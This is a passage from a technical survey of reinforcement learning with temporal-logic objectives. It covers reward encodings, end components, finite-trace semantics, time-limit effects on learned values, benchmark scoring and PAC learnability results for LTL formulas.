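A reward of 1 for reaching the goal corrects this only if success is likely enough. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a dead end with a reward of −1, its expected total is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. At p = 0.4 this is −0.2, so the optimal policy never tries. It satisfies the formula with probability 0, while trying would satisfy it with probability 0.4. The rewards of 1 and −1 that Jackermeier and Abate use in training have this effect whenever the best chance of success is below one half and the agent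 can wait safely. Discounting doesn't help if success and failure come equally late, because it shrinks both rewards by the same factor. A penalty of c makes trying better than waiting only if c < p/(1 − p), which is 0.67 in this example, but the learner doesn't know p.

### Values that support themselves

In the two-state example, the agent's values were correct. Without a discount, a learner may also converge to wrong values, as in the earlier example from Xuan and colleagues, where an algorithm could assign a dead end the value 2.

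Xuan and colleagues prove that the Bellman equation for a fixed policy has only one solution if the discount at the non-accepting states is below 1. If that discount is 1, the values must be set to 0 in every region that the policy can't leave and that contains no accepting states for the solution to be unique.

Finding these regions normally requires knowing which transitions are possible. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, prove that it is enough to start with all values at 0. The values in those regions then stay at 0, since each update only averages zeros. Elsewhere, the discount at accepting states gradually removes the error. After k updates, the error is at most

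(1 − (1 − γ_B)εⁿ)^⌊k/(n+1)⌋

times the largest true value. Here γ_B is the discount at accepting states, ε is the smallest transition probability, and n is the number of non-accepting states outside the regions with value 0. For n = 5, ε = 0.5 and γ_B = 0.99, the bound guarantees an error below 1 per cent after about 88,000 updates. This is a worst case, and the proof assumes that the algorithm knows the transition probabilities.

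Both results concern a fixed policy. When the agent can choose its actions, setting dead ends to 0 is no longer enough. Suppose an agent can stay in a room or leave through a door that leads to the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a dead end. The equation for the room's value is V = max(V, 0.5), which is true for any V of at least 0.5. The room isn't a dead end, so its value should not be set to 0. A learner that starts with V = 0 finds the true value, 0.5, but one that starts with V = 1, perhaps to encourage exploration, keeps that value forever because staying leads back to a room already valued at 1. The agent then strictly prefers staying to leaving, so breaking ties differently doesn't help.

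The room and the action *stay* form an end component. Palasamudram and colleagues show how end components also prevent algorithms that compute lower and upper bounds on each value from converging. In their example, the agent reaches the goal from the start with probability 0.5 and otherwise enters a pair of states where it moves back and forth. The bounds in this pair begin at 0 and 1 and never change, because the algorithm copies each state's bounds from the other state. The start state's bounds therefore remain at 0.5 and 1, although its true value is 0.5.

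### Random choices and deadlines

If the values are exact and the environment is finite, a simple remedy for F goal is to choose at random among the actions with the highest value. These actions keep the expected value of the agent's position constant, and from every state with a value above 0, some sequence of them can lead to the goal. The agent therefore eventually reaches either the goal or a state with value 0. Because the expected value never changes, it reaches the goal with the highest possible probability.

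In the two-state example, this agent goes with probability 1/2 at each step, so it is certain to go eventually. But learned values are rarely tied exactly. If the estimate for waiting is slightly too high, the agent will wait every time. Random exploration can hide this problem during training because the agent sometimes goes by chance. Once exploration is switched off, it no longer does.

In Voloshin and colleagues' experiments with continuous actions, the agent first decides whether to jump by flipping a weighted coin, and it learns the weight. If the probability of jumping stays above some fixed positive number, the agent is certain to jump eventually, but eventual discounting does not itself keep that probability from falling to 0.

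To remove the tie, So and colleagues add a timer to the state. It falls by 1 at each step, and the agent must finish before it goes below 0. The timer starts at the fewest steps in which a run with the best score can finish. From state 0 this is 1, so going succeeds and waiting fails.

The agent can do without the timer if it recomputes the shortest sufficient deadline in each state and takes the first step of a plan that meets it. Each step shortens the remaining plan by at least one, so the agent can't keep postponing the goal. An algorithm can find these actions by solving the problem for horizons of 0 steps, 1 step, 2 steps and so on. For each state, it stores the best action at the first horizon where the value reaches its final level.

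The proof requires deterministic transitions and finitely many possible scores. If scores could keep improving towards a limit, there might be no best run and therefore no shortest deadline. The construction also doesn't cover every formula. For example, it can't handle G(a ∨ F(b ∧ F c)), although So and colleagues can rewrite some other formulas that seem to fall outside their class.

Random transitions are a more serious obstacle. With the rod, n pushes succeed with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is below the best possible value of 1 for every n. No deadline is long enough to reach 1, so there is no shortest sufficient deadline. With a deadline of 20 pushes, the chance of failure would be less than one in a million. But if each push worked with probability 0.001, 20 pushes would succeed only about 2 per cent of the time, and a learner doesn't know this probability in advance.

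A different rule works for F goal in finite random environments. Among the best-valued actions, the agent picks one that has some chance of reducing the number of transitions still needed to reach the goal. The rule requires exact values and a map of the possible transitions, but no deadline.

### Collapsing end components

Palasamudram and colleagues merge each maximal end component (one that no larger end component contains) into a single state that keeps all the original actions. Actions that stay inside the component get the value 0, or 1 if the component contains the goal. In the room example, staying is now worth 0 and taking the door is worth 0.5, so the false solutions disappear. This also breaks the tie in the two-state example, where waiting in state 0 is now worth 0 and going is worth 1.

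The algorithm turns the result back into a policy for the original environment by having the agent go to a state with the best exit and take that exit.

The learner first has to decide whether a set of states is an end component, since an action that has always kept it inside the set may have a rare exit. If the exit has probability p, n attempts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep the probability of missing it below 1 per cent, the learner must try each action 459 times for p = 0.01 and 4,603 times for p = 0.001. The learner sets p to its current guess at the smallest transition probability, so it may overlook a rare exit early on and correct the error later.

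Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, assume that there are no maximal end components (MECs) outside the final states, so every policy eventually reaches a final state. They use Q-learning without a discount, fix the value of the goal at 1 and the value of every other final state at 0, and start the remaining values at 0.

The usual convergence proof for Q-learning relies on the discount to shrink errors at every update. Chang and Bansal instead use T, the longest expected time from a state to a final state under any policy. Each step lowers T by at least one on average. If each state's error is divided by its T, a full update with known probabilities multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − 1/T_max, where T_max is the largest T of any state. For T_max = 100, this bound is the same as for a discount of 0.99. But T appears only in the proof, so unlike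 a discount it doesn't make the agent favor earlier rewards.

They also prove that the policy that always takes a best-valued action eventually becomes optimal. They point out that with an end component, such a policy could cycle forever and never reach the goal. It can keep waiting only if waiting does not lower the value. If each step in state 0 carried a 1 per cent risk of a dead end, waiting once before going would have a value of only 0.99, and going at once would be the only best action.

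Three of the nine benchmarks in the experiments contained end components, which Chang and Bansal collapsed before learning began. Collapsing them normally requires knowing the possible transitions, so the method doesn't yet learn from scratch in arbitrary environments. Chang and Bansal name this as the next problem. A version of their method that replays each episode backwards brought the value error below 0.01 on all nine benchmarks. The method of Palasamudram and colleagues did so on only two within 36 hours. On one of those two, it needed 930 million samples, while the backward-replay version needed 7.

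The difference is smaller for choosing policies than these figures suggest. On six benchmarks the best success probability is 1, and Chang and Bansal explain the fast results there with a theorem about environments where every reachable final state is a goal. Without end components, every policy in such an environment succeeds with certainty, so the agent has no need to learn which action to take. On a seventh benchmark, the best probability is 0.00002, so an initial estimate of 0 is already accurate enough.

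The other two benchmarks are a better test. To keep its error below 0.01, the new method needed about 10,000 samples on one and 10 million on the other, while the older method never did so on either. But value error is a harsh measure for the older method, which often finds a good policy long before its bounds meet. On a dining philosophers benchmark, its policy settled at stage 2, but its bounds only began to converge around stage 16.

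### Filters that keep the formula satisfiable

So and colleagues also use their values as a safety filter for another policy's actions. The filter lets an action through if the agent could still satisfy the formula afterwards, and otherwise substitutes an action with the highest value. They prove that if the agent can satisfy the formula at the start, it will still be able to at every later step.

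The filter doesn't ensure that the agent ever satisfies the formula. In the two-state example, it would let an agent wait forever, because state 1 always remains one step away. The filter guarantees success only for formulas that an agent satisfies just by always remaining able to satisfy them. This holds, as So and colleagues show, if the formula contains no "until", or if every "until" has a time bound. F goal doesn't qualify, since F is shorthand for an "until" without a bound. "Reach the goal within 60 steps" does, because the filter must intervene if the agent waits too long.

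However, a bound changes the task. At the fork described earlier, a bound of 50 steps would make the safe 100-step route a failure, so the formula itself would make the risky short route the best choice.

So and colleagues demonstrate the filter in a grid world with two agents. The agents must reach a worksite within 60 steps and eventually stay there, collect their gear before entering, keep visiting wood and a saw, and fetch a key before opening doors. They must also avoid walls and stay exactly two cells apart. One agent follows a policy for this task, while the other only seeks coffee or, in a second test, tea. The pair completed the task in both tests when the filter covered the whole formula, but they blocked each other and failed when it covered only the safety rules.

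The second demonstration used a small Crazyflie drone with a policy whose only goal was to reach the worksite. Without a filter, or with one for safety alone, the drone crashed or got trapped. It completed the task only with the filter for the whole formula.

In their grid-world tests, So and colleagues present two demonstrations of their guarantee, but the formulas in both contain parts without a time bound, such as the repeated visits to wood and saw. An agent could fetch the key, reach the worksite on time and then stand still. The filter would never intervene as long as wood and saw remained reachable, and the agent would violate the formula. The successful runs therefore also depended on the policies that the filter was checking. Requiring a visit to each place at least every 100 steps would bring this part under the guarantee, but it would also rule out runs with longer gaps that satisfy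 the original formula.

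## Episodes that end: finite horizons and truncated traces

A time bound inside a formula changes the task explicitly, but training usually adds a second bound that the formula doesn't mention, because the simulator resets after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two cases. In the first, the deadline is part of the task, as when a courier's shift ends at step 100 and nothing afterwards counts. In the second, the agent should keep going indefinitely, and the designer resets the simulator only to give the learner more varied experience. An LTL formula over infinite runs describes a task of the second kind, but many rewards are defined as if the reset ended the task.

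### A crash just after the horizon

Suppose the formula is G ¬hazard, episodes last 100 steps, and an episode scores 1 if the agent avoids the hazard throughout and 0 otherwise. One policy follows a ledge that is safe until step 120, when the agent is certain to enter the hazard. Another has a 5 per cent chance of entering the hazard at the start but is safe forever afterwards. The first policy has an expected score of 1 and the second 0.95, so the first is optimal even though it satisfies the formula with probability 0 and the second satisfies it with probability 0.95.

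If the shift really ends at step 100, the first policy is right because the crash never happens. The score is wrong only if the run would have continued past that step.

Ordinary discounting gives the right ranking in this example. At γ = 0.99, the expected penalty is about 0.30 for the ledge and 0.05 for the early risk. Discounting gives a distant crash less weight, whereas a time limit gives no weight to a crash after the cutoff. A horizon of 120 steps would also give the right ranking, but it would still exclude a crash at step 140. The horizon needed depends on how long the environment takes to return to its recurrent states, which the learner doesn't know.

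For F goal, a time limit, like the 50-step bound at the fork, turns a slow but certain route into a failure. But it also prevents indefinite deferral, since an agent that never stops waiting fails too.

### LTL over finite traces

If episodes really end, the formula needs a meaning on finite sequences. LTLf, the finite-trace variant of LTL, supplies one. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define truth at each position i of a trace whose final position is *last*. Basic facts, "not" and "and" work as before. The temporal operators stop at the end:

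- X φ is true at i if i < *last* and φ is true at i + 1;
- φ U ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some j with i ≤ j ≤ *last*, and φ is true at every k with i ≤ k < j.

On a finite trace, F φ means that φ holds at some position from the current one to the end, and G φ means that φ holds at every such position. At the last step, X φ is false for every φ because there is no next step.

On a finite trace, GF p requires that, from every position, p holds there or later in the trace. No position follows the last one, so p must hold there. If it does, that one occurrence is enough for every earlier position too. FG p requires some position from which p holds until the end. Any such stretch includes the last position, and the last position alone is long enough. Both formulas therefore mean "p holds at the last position".

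On a finite trace, GF upright and FG upright both depend only on whether the pendulum is upright when the episode stops. The pendulum that keeps swinging up and falling can therefore no longer satisfy one formula without the other.

This creates a loophole. Suppose the formula is GF charge, and an agent can either use a disposable charger that works once and then leaves it stranded, or try to reach a permanent charger, which succeeds with probability 0.9. Going to the disposable charger on the final step scores 1, compared with 0.9 for trying to reach the permanent one. But over an infinite trace, the policy that uses the disposable charger satisfies the formula with probability 0.

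Some formulas that an agent can satisfy on an infinite run can't be satisfied on any finite trace. If an agent has to keep returning to both a kitchen and an office, then on a finite trace it must be in both rooms at the last step. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, give a similar formula, in which a must happen, every a must be followed by a later b, every b must be followed by a later a, and the two never occur at the same step. An infinite run can satisfy this by alternating between a and b, but on a finite trace the last a or b has nothing after it. When the reward depends on satisfying such a formula, every policy scores 0, so every policy is optimal.

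### Three readings of a truncated trace

*Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, by Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, adds two other readings for a trace that was merely cut short. The setting is hardware testing, where a simulation stops long before the device would. Under one reading, a test fails unless it ran long enough to meet every obligation, which an engineer may want. Under the other, only definite errors count as failures, which suits a monitor running alongside another test.

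When the rest of the run could still affect the result, the strong reading returns false and the weak reading returns true. Formally, both evaluate operators past the end of the trace, where every formula holds under the weak reading and none holds under the strong. A negated formula holds under one reading exactly when the original formula fails under the other. The neutral reading is the ordinary finite-trace semantics of LTLf. The table applies all three readings to a finite trace.

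| Formula | Strong | Neutral | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| F goal | true if the agent has reached the goal | same as strong | always true |
| G ¬hazard | always false | true if there has been no hazard | same as neutral |
| GF charge | always false | true if the agent is charging at the last step | always true |
| G(request → F grant) | always false | true if no request came after the last grant | always true |

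The last formula requires a grant at or after every request. Under the strong reading it fails on every trace, because G also covers the steps past the end, where nothing holds. Under the weak reading it succeeds on every trace, because a grant could still come after the end. A reward based on either reading gives all policies the same score, so the agent cannot learn from it.

With a deadline, the weak reading does distinguish policies. If each request needs a grant within ten steps, the weak reading counts a violation once ten steps pass without a grant, but does not count requests still within their deadline when the episode stops. An agent that knows the time remaining can therefore ignore the final requests without penalty. The neutral reading counts those requests as failures, so it encourages the agent to avoid requests near the end or rush to grant them.

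Rushing can be harmful even without a deadline. Suppose a server answers each request three steps after it arrives. From the step after each grant, a new request arrives with probability 0.1 per step. The average cycle lasts 13 steps, and a request is open in three of them, so about 23 per cent of long episodes end with an open request. The server satisfies the formula on an infinite run with probability 1 but has a neutral score of only 0.77. Suppose the server also has an emergency action that grants everything at once but permanently breaks it. Using this as the final action puts a grant in the last label, so the whole trace satisfies the formula and the score rises to 1. If the run continued, however, later requests would never get an answer.

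The strong and weak readings are poor rewards for such formulas, but they are useful for measurement. Eisner and colleagues prove that if a prefix satisfies a formula strongly, so does every continuation, and that every prefix of a satisfying run satisfies it weakly. On infinite runs, all three readings agree with ordinary LTL. For a fixed policy and any horizon, this gives

P(strongly true) ≤ satisfaction probability ≤ P(weakly true).

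The neutral score lies between the same two bounds, but it can be above or below the satisfaction probability. It equals the lower bound for F goal and the upper bound for G ¬hazard. For G(request → F grant), the bounds are 0 and 1, so nothing about the infinite formula follows from the neutral score alone.

Another option is to treat "undecided" as a separate truth value, as LTL3, a multi-valued logic for monitoring, does. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) studies this logic. A reward must still assign a number to "undecided". If the formula is undecided after every finite prefix, as GF charge is, all policies receive that number.

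### Formulas that keep their meaning

Some formulas mean the same on finite and infinite traces, provided we specify what follows the end. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali extend each finite trace with infinitely many steps in which a special fact, *end*, is true and every other fact is false. They call a formula insensitive to infiniteness if, for every finite trace, it is true under LTLf exactly when it is true on the extended trace under ordinary LTL.

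They also give a mechanical test for insensitivity, which rewrites the formula so that every "eventually" must come true before *end* and every "always" stops applying at *end*. The original formula is insensitive exactly when it agrees with the rewritten one on all extended traces, which a standard LTL tool can check.

F goal passes, and so does G(request → F grant), because no requests arrive after the end. G upright fails because *upright* becomes false after the end, while G ¬hazard passes because *hazard* also becomes false. The test result therefore depends on the choice of basic facts. If *upright* means exactly "no hazard", then G upright and G ¬hazard describe the same behaviour before the end, yet only G ¬hazard passes.

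De Giacomo and colleagues ran the test on the 18 standard patterns of DECLARE, a language for describing business processes. All passed except one, which is meant to forbid b directly after a. They write it with an equivalence, although their explanation fits the implication G(a → X ¬b). On a finite trace ending in a, this implication fails because there is no next step. Replacing X with a weaker "next" that is automatically true at the last step fixes the problem.

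GF charge and FG upright both fail the test, because neither charge nor upright can hold after the trace ends. An alternative convention, which De Giacomo and colleagues attribute to Bauer and Haslum, repeats the last label forever. Each formula then holds exactly when its fact holds at the last step, as in LTLf. The finite reading is therefore correct for an agent that stays in its final position forever. For example, a rod that is upright at the last step satisfies FG upright if the agent holds it there from then on.

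Neither extension describes an episode that a time limit has interrupted. G(request → F grant) passes the test, but the emergency action is still a loophole in the server example, where requests would have kept arriving after the time limit.

### LTLf as a reward

LTLf is popular for rewards partly because it needs only a finite automaton that accepts a trace if the run ends in an accepting state. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) describe the usual construction, which builds the product MDP with this simpler automaton and gives a binary reward that depends on the automaton's state. Their warehouse robot must pick up a box and then deliver it. This task is a guarantee formula, so a robot that has made the delivery has also satisfied the formula over infinite traces, whatever it does next.

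They extend LTLf so that its basic facts can be statements such as "the robot is within distance r of the object and the object weighs less than 10", and use a general-purpose solver to evaluate them. This makes tasks easier to specify, but the temporal operators are still interpreted over finite traces. Their MDPs also have a discount factor below 1, so an optimal policy can still favor finishing sooner, even when the task truly ends.

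The timing of the reward matters too. Ending the episode with a reward at the first accepting state suits the delivery task, but for G ¬hazard it would reward the agent after a single safe step, because the trace so far already satisfies the formula. Giving a reward of 1 at every step where the trace so far satisfies GF charge rewards each step at the charger, so the agent again prefers frequent visits. This scheme gives the same reward for FG upright as for GF upright, so an agent could earn it by repeatedly swinging the pendulum up.

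Restraining bolts, a 2019 method by De Giacomo and colleagues, place a logical monitor beside the learner. Olivieri and colleagues note that the monitor can use features of the world that the agent doesn't observe. Work by Camacho and colleagues, also from 2019, supports automatic reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning. Yang and colleagues put both among methods that use temporal operators with a different semantics from LTL, and leave open how learnable such objectives are. So neither their impossibility result for infinite formulas nor guarantees for the finite objective automatically carry over to the other case.

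### How a time limit distorts learned values

A time limit can cause errors even if the reward is a sound encoding of the infinite task. Many algorithms use bootstrapping, which estimates a state's value by adding the next reward to the discounted estimate for the following state. At a real ending there is no following state, so the algorithm uses the reward alone. If it does the same at a time limit, it assigns zero value to everything beyond the limit.

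Suppose an agent earns 1 for every safe step, can stay safely in one state forever, and uses γ = 0.99. The true value of that state is 100. With 100-step episodes, one update in a hundred treats the state as final. The estimate V then settles where

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V,

which gives about 50. The limit acts like a second discount factor of 0.99 for an agent that stays put. This also affects methods that deliberately leave waiting undiscounted, such as eventual discounting, because treating the limit as an ending discounts the wait after all.

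Pardo and colleagues propose a different fix for each kind of task. If the deadline is real, the agent should observe the time remaining. In their example, an agent can stay in place for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, but each later step in the trap gives −1. The best policy is to stay in place until the final action and then jump, which an agent can't learn without observing the time remaining.

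If the limit is only a training device, giving the agent a clock is the wrong fix, because it helps the agent exploit the cut-off. On a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, agents with a clock learned to throw themselves forward at the end of a 300-step episode, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". This gains distance within the episode, but the robot would fall if the simulation continued.

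The fix for this case is to keep bootstrapping at the limit. The simulator still resets, but the update includes the estimated value of the state where the run stopped. In a product MDP, this must be the value of the product state, so that the learner doesn't lose the automaton's progress.

The choice affects the policy in a small grid where one corner gives a reward of 50, the opposite corner gives 20, each move gives −1, and episodes last three steps. An agent that treats the limit as an ending and has no clock always heads for the nearer goal, even when there is too little time to reach it. An agent with a clock stays put when neither goal is within reach. An agent that bootstraps at the limit heads for the 50-reward corner from anywhere, which is the best policy without a time limit.

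The repair had its clearest measured effect on Hopper, where an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000. The agent with the repair reached far more targets than the standard one. The repair also made learning from stored experience much less sensitive to how much the agent stored.

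But bootstrapping can only pass on values the agent has learned. If every episode starts at the beginning of the ledge and stops at step 100, the agent never sees the crash at step 120, and its estimate for the last state it reaches can stay too high. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states for this reason. An episode that starts halfway along the ledge would include the crash, and bootstrapping could then propagate its low value back to the beginning.

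### Scores from finite rollouts

In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) evaluates learned policies using LTLf at a fixed horizon and asks whether a satisfied clause played any part in the result. For example, G(request → F grant) is vacuously satisfied on a trace without requests, even if the agent would never have granted one.

In one test, an agent crosses a frozen lake and has to reach the goal, avoid the holes, and visit a reset square at some point after any visit to an activation square. The audit replaces "reset" with "false" in the formula, which turns the last clause into a ban on activation. If a successful trace still satisfies the changed formula, the agent never visited an activation square, so no reset was required. A policy's vacuity is the proportion of its successful traces that satisfy the changed formula.

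Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards: the ordinary task reward, a single reward for satisfying the formula, and a shaped version of that single reward. The audit compared each policy's vacuity with the average for other policies that had nearly the same return and satisfaction probability. On average, vacuity was 0.24 higher than in the comparison group with the single reward and 0.17 lower with the shaped reward. For the task reward, the difference was not clearly different from zero. The map did not require vacuous policies, since a route that used the reset was equally successful.

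In a taxi task with a horizon of 22 steps, every learned policy avoided the situation that would have required a maintenance visit, and so satisfied the maintenance clause without triggering it. An agent that avoids the situation forever also satisfies the infinite formula, so this isn't a loophole in itself. But the score gives no evidence about what the taxi would do if the situation arose at step 23.

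Another formula requires a controller that opens or closes a water valve to stay in the new mode for two more steps. Because X is false at the last step, a switch in either of the final two steps counts as a violation, no matter how the controller would have continued. The finite score therefore rewards avoiding late switches, even though the infinite formula permits them.

The audit also found learning failures that a satisfaction score can't explain. In a 9 × 9 grid where the agent had to visit coloured cells in order, none of the 28 agents learned to satisfy the formula with either the task reward or the single reward, even in checks with one and two million episodes respectively. All 28 succeeded with the shaped reward. The shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the single reward, so the difference came from how easily the agents could learn.

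Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause and retraining can fail to show whether the clause influenced training. A policy that is certain to satisfy the stronger formula is also optimal for the weaker one, so any change in behaviour may only reflect how the learner chose among tied policies. In 173 published specifications, only 631 of the 4,526 places where one could weaken a formula passed even a basic screen for a valid experiment.

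*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) scores finite and infinite tasks differently. For finite tasks, which an agent can complete, it reports how often the agent succeeds, violates the formula or runs out of time. Each result averages five training runs with 100 test trajectories each. The benchmark has 19 variants of navigation and robot-arm environments, including a grid of letters, a plane with coloured zones, and an arm that reaches into coloured regions.

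These figures bound the satisfaction probability because success and violation are both final for such formulas. On unfamiliar tasks in the coloured zones, DeepLTL succeeded in 71 per cent of trajectories and violated the formula in 13 per cent. Apart from sampling error, its average satisfaction probability on these tasks is therefore between 0.71 and 0.87, depending on what would have happened in the runs that timed out. For an older system, LTL2Action, the range is 0.04 to 0.60.

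For infinite tasks, Guo and colleagues report the percentage of trajectories that break a safety rule and the average number of accepting visits on the rest, rather than a success rate. The table shows both measures for three systems. Recurrence means returning to several places forever, and persistence means eventually staying in one.

| Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, recurrence | 2.2 visits, 56% violations | 13.0 visits, 37% | 49.5 visits, 3% |
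| Zones, recurrence | 30.3 visits, 46% | 44.6 visits, 34% | 54.9 visits, 4% |
| Zones, persistence | 2,048 visits, 23% | 7,039 visits, 17% | 8,042 visits, 4% |
| Robot arm, persistence | 1.9 visits, 18% | 0.8 visits, 3% | 1.0 visits, 0% |

Guo and colleagues are right to leave out the success rate, since no finite trajectory can confirm these formulas. The violation rate still gives an upper bound on the probability of satisfying them. For example, GenZ-LTL can satisfy the recurrence formulas in the zones with an average probability of at most about 0.96. The visit counts provide no lower bound and are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the length of these trajectories. The stated limit for the zones is 1,000 steps, but some average visit counts are far above it.

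A policy can also have a low violation rate without doing the task, since an arm that never moved could have a rate of zero. The arm under GenZ-LTL broke no safety rule but averaged only one accepting visit. An arm that settled in its region would normally collect one at every step, so this arm probably seldom stayed there.

The violation rate also doesn't show how risk develops over time. A rate of 4 per cent could come entirely from difficult starting positions, and the agent might then satisfy the formula with probability 0.96. It could also come from a constant risk, as with the leaking charger loop, which would make the satisfaction probability 0. Reporting when the violations happened would help distinguish these cases, although a trajectory that stops at step 100 still can't reveal a crash at step 120.

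## What a finite amount of experience can guarantee

Finite trajectories leave uncertainty about how well a fixed policy satisfies a formula. Learning is harder because it also requires finding a good policy from such data. For most formulas, no learning algorithm is guaranteed to find one within a fixed number of samples in every environment, whatever reward it uses.

### The guarantee and the theorem

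PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With both at 0.1, the learner must return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within 0.1 of the best achievable, and it must succeed at least 90 per cent of the time. It gets N samples, where N can depend on ε, δ, the formula, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

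Yang and colleagues also require N to grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that a learner can meet this guarantee in every environment if and only if the formula is finitary. "a holds now and at the next step" is therefore learnable in this sense, while F goal, G ¬hazard, GF charge and FG upright are not. Non-finitary formulas remain unlearnable even if the learner can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state.

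The positive half of the result uses a reward. If the first H labels settle a formula, a finite automaton can read them and give a reward of 1 when it first accepts. No reward can come after step H, so the expected undiscounted total over H steps equals the satisfaction probability. An existing algorithm for fixed-length tasks then provides the guarantee, though this can require many samples. The algorithm's sample bound contains a term proportional to H⁴/ε. For H = 100 and ε = 0.1, H⁴/ε is a billion, and the term also multiplies this by the number of actions and the square of the number of product states.

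### Two environments that look the same

The negative half uses the two environments described earlier. In each, one action leads to the goal with probability p at each attempt, and the other leads to a trap with the same probability. The environments differ only in which action leads to the goal and which to the trap. The proof for F goal has three steps.

1. Every policy eventually leaves the starting state with probability 1. Whichever action takes it out succeeds in one environment and fails in the other, so a policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. The best achievable is 1 in both. For any ε below 1/2, no policy can be within ε of the best in both environments.
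2. Until the learner sees a transition out of the starting state, its data have the same distribution in both environments. Its chances of returning a good policy in the two environments then add up to at most 1, so in one of them the chance is at most 1/2.
3. The probability that N samples contain no such transition is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In one environment, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this below δ, it needs

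N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. The bound grows without limit as p approaches 0, even with ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions fixed. No finite number of samples is therefore enough for every p, so dropping the polynomial requirement wouldn't help.

The bound is also exact for this pair of environments. Suppose a learner knows that p is at least 0.001. It can try 1,609 times, choose the right action if it has seen a way out, and flip a coin if it hasn't. It then fails with probability at most 0.1.

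### From one formula to every non-finitary formula

To extend the proof beyond F goal, Yang and colleagues define uncommittable words. An accepting uncommittable word is an infinite sequence of labels that satisfies the formula and ends by repeating some block forever, but would violate the formula if it switched to a certain other continuation after any number of repetitions. For G ¬hazard, a run that stays safe forever is such a word. A rejecting uncommittable word violates the formula, but would satisfy it after such a switch. For F goal, this is a run that never reaches the goal but always could.

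Such a word gives a new pair of mirror-image environments. A loop that produces the repeated block replaces the single waiting state. At the end of each round, one action leads with probability p to a place where the block repeats forever, and the other leads with probability p to a place that produces the other continuation. Otherwise, another round begins.

Suppose the formula is GF charge and the agent is at a temporary charger. One action leads with probability p to a permanent charger, the other leads with probability p to a room without a charger, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. While it stays, it charges at every step, so its run looks successful, but the learner gets no information about which action leads to the permanent charger. The agent leaves the temporary charger with probability 1, so it satisfies GF charge with the same probability that it reaches the permanent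 charger. The bound for F goal therefore applies unchanged.

Every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word of at least one kind. The proof uses a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula. If no accepting cycle reachable from the start has a path to a rejecting cycle, a run that enters an accepting cycle is certain to satisfy the formula. Every satisfying run then has a finite prefix that confirms it, so the formula is a guarantee formula. Any formula outside that class must therefore have a reachable accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting one, and the labels along this route form an accepting uncommittable word. Exchanging accepting and rejecting in this argument gives a rejecting uncommittable word for any formula that isn't a safety formula. A formula in both classes is finitary, so a non-finitary formula falls outside at least one.

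### How existing algorithms fared

Yang and colleagues also measured how many samples existing algorithms need. They combined five reward schemes, including those of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues, with three standard learning algorithms. One test used F goal in an environment of the kind just described, with ε set to 0.1, five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001, and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they repeated the training until they could precisely estimate how often the learned policy was within ε of the best.

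For every p, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but the rise took more samples when p was smaller. A second test, in a grid where the agent sometimes fails to move, led to the same conclusion. The experiment shows that the dependence on p affects methods people use, though it can't prove the theorem, which covers all possible algorithms.

Yang and colleagues write that the number of samples needed for a success rate of 0.9 grows "exponentially" as p decreases, which is misleading if it suggests exponential growth in 1/p. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the lower bound is roughly log(1/(2δ))/p, and making p ten times smaller raises it about tenfold. The wording probably comes from the spacing of the experiment. Each value of p is about 3.2 times smaller than the one before, so a sample requirement proportional to 1/p is multiplied by about 3.2 at each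 step and grows exponentially with the number of steps.

If a rare transition has probability p = 1/1000, the learner needs thousands of samples in this environment, which a simulator can easily provide. But the learner doesn't know p, so it can't tell how many samples are enough.

### A second proof, for safety

Alur and colleagues proved a similar result at the same time, with a different definition of the guarantee. Their learner runs forever and outputs a new policy after every step. The guarantee requires that, with high probability, at most N of these policies are worse than the best by more than ε, where N again must not depend on the transition probabilities.

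The proof concerns G ¬hazard. An agent can stay in its starting state or move permanently to a second state, and neither state is a hazard. In the first environment, the agent enters the hazard from the second state with a tiny probability η at each step, so it should stay in its starting state. In the second environment, the starting state carries this risk instead, so the agent should move. No policy is nearly optimal in both environments.

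Suppose a learner met the guarantee with probability 0.9 in either environment. If η is small enough, the first 2N + 1 steps show no leak with probability at least 0.9, so the learner meets the guarantee and no leak occurs in those steps with probability at least 0.8. When the same learner runs in an environment with no leaks, then, at most N of its first 2N + 1 policies are bad for the first environment with probability at least 0.8, and the same holds for the second. These two events can't happen in the same run, because each policy is bad for at least one of the environments, which makes at least 2N + 1 failures in total, while the two bounds together allow only 2N. Their probabilities can therefore add up to at most 1, but they add up to at least 1.6.

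The proof can be adapted to F goal, but it is less general than the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which covers each non-finitary formula separately. Since an average reward can express G ¬hazard exactly, the proof also implies that no learner can have a PAC guarantee for average reward in every environment. The translation of Le and colleagues therefore gives the right optimal policies but doesn't make them any easier to find with a guarantee.

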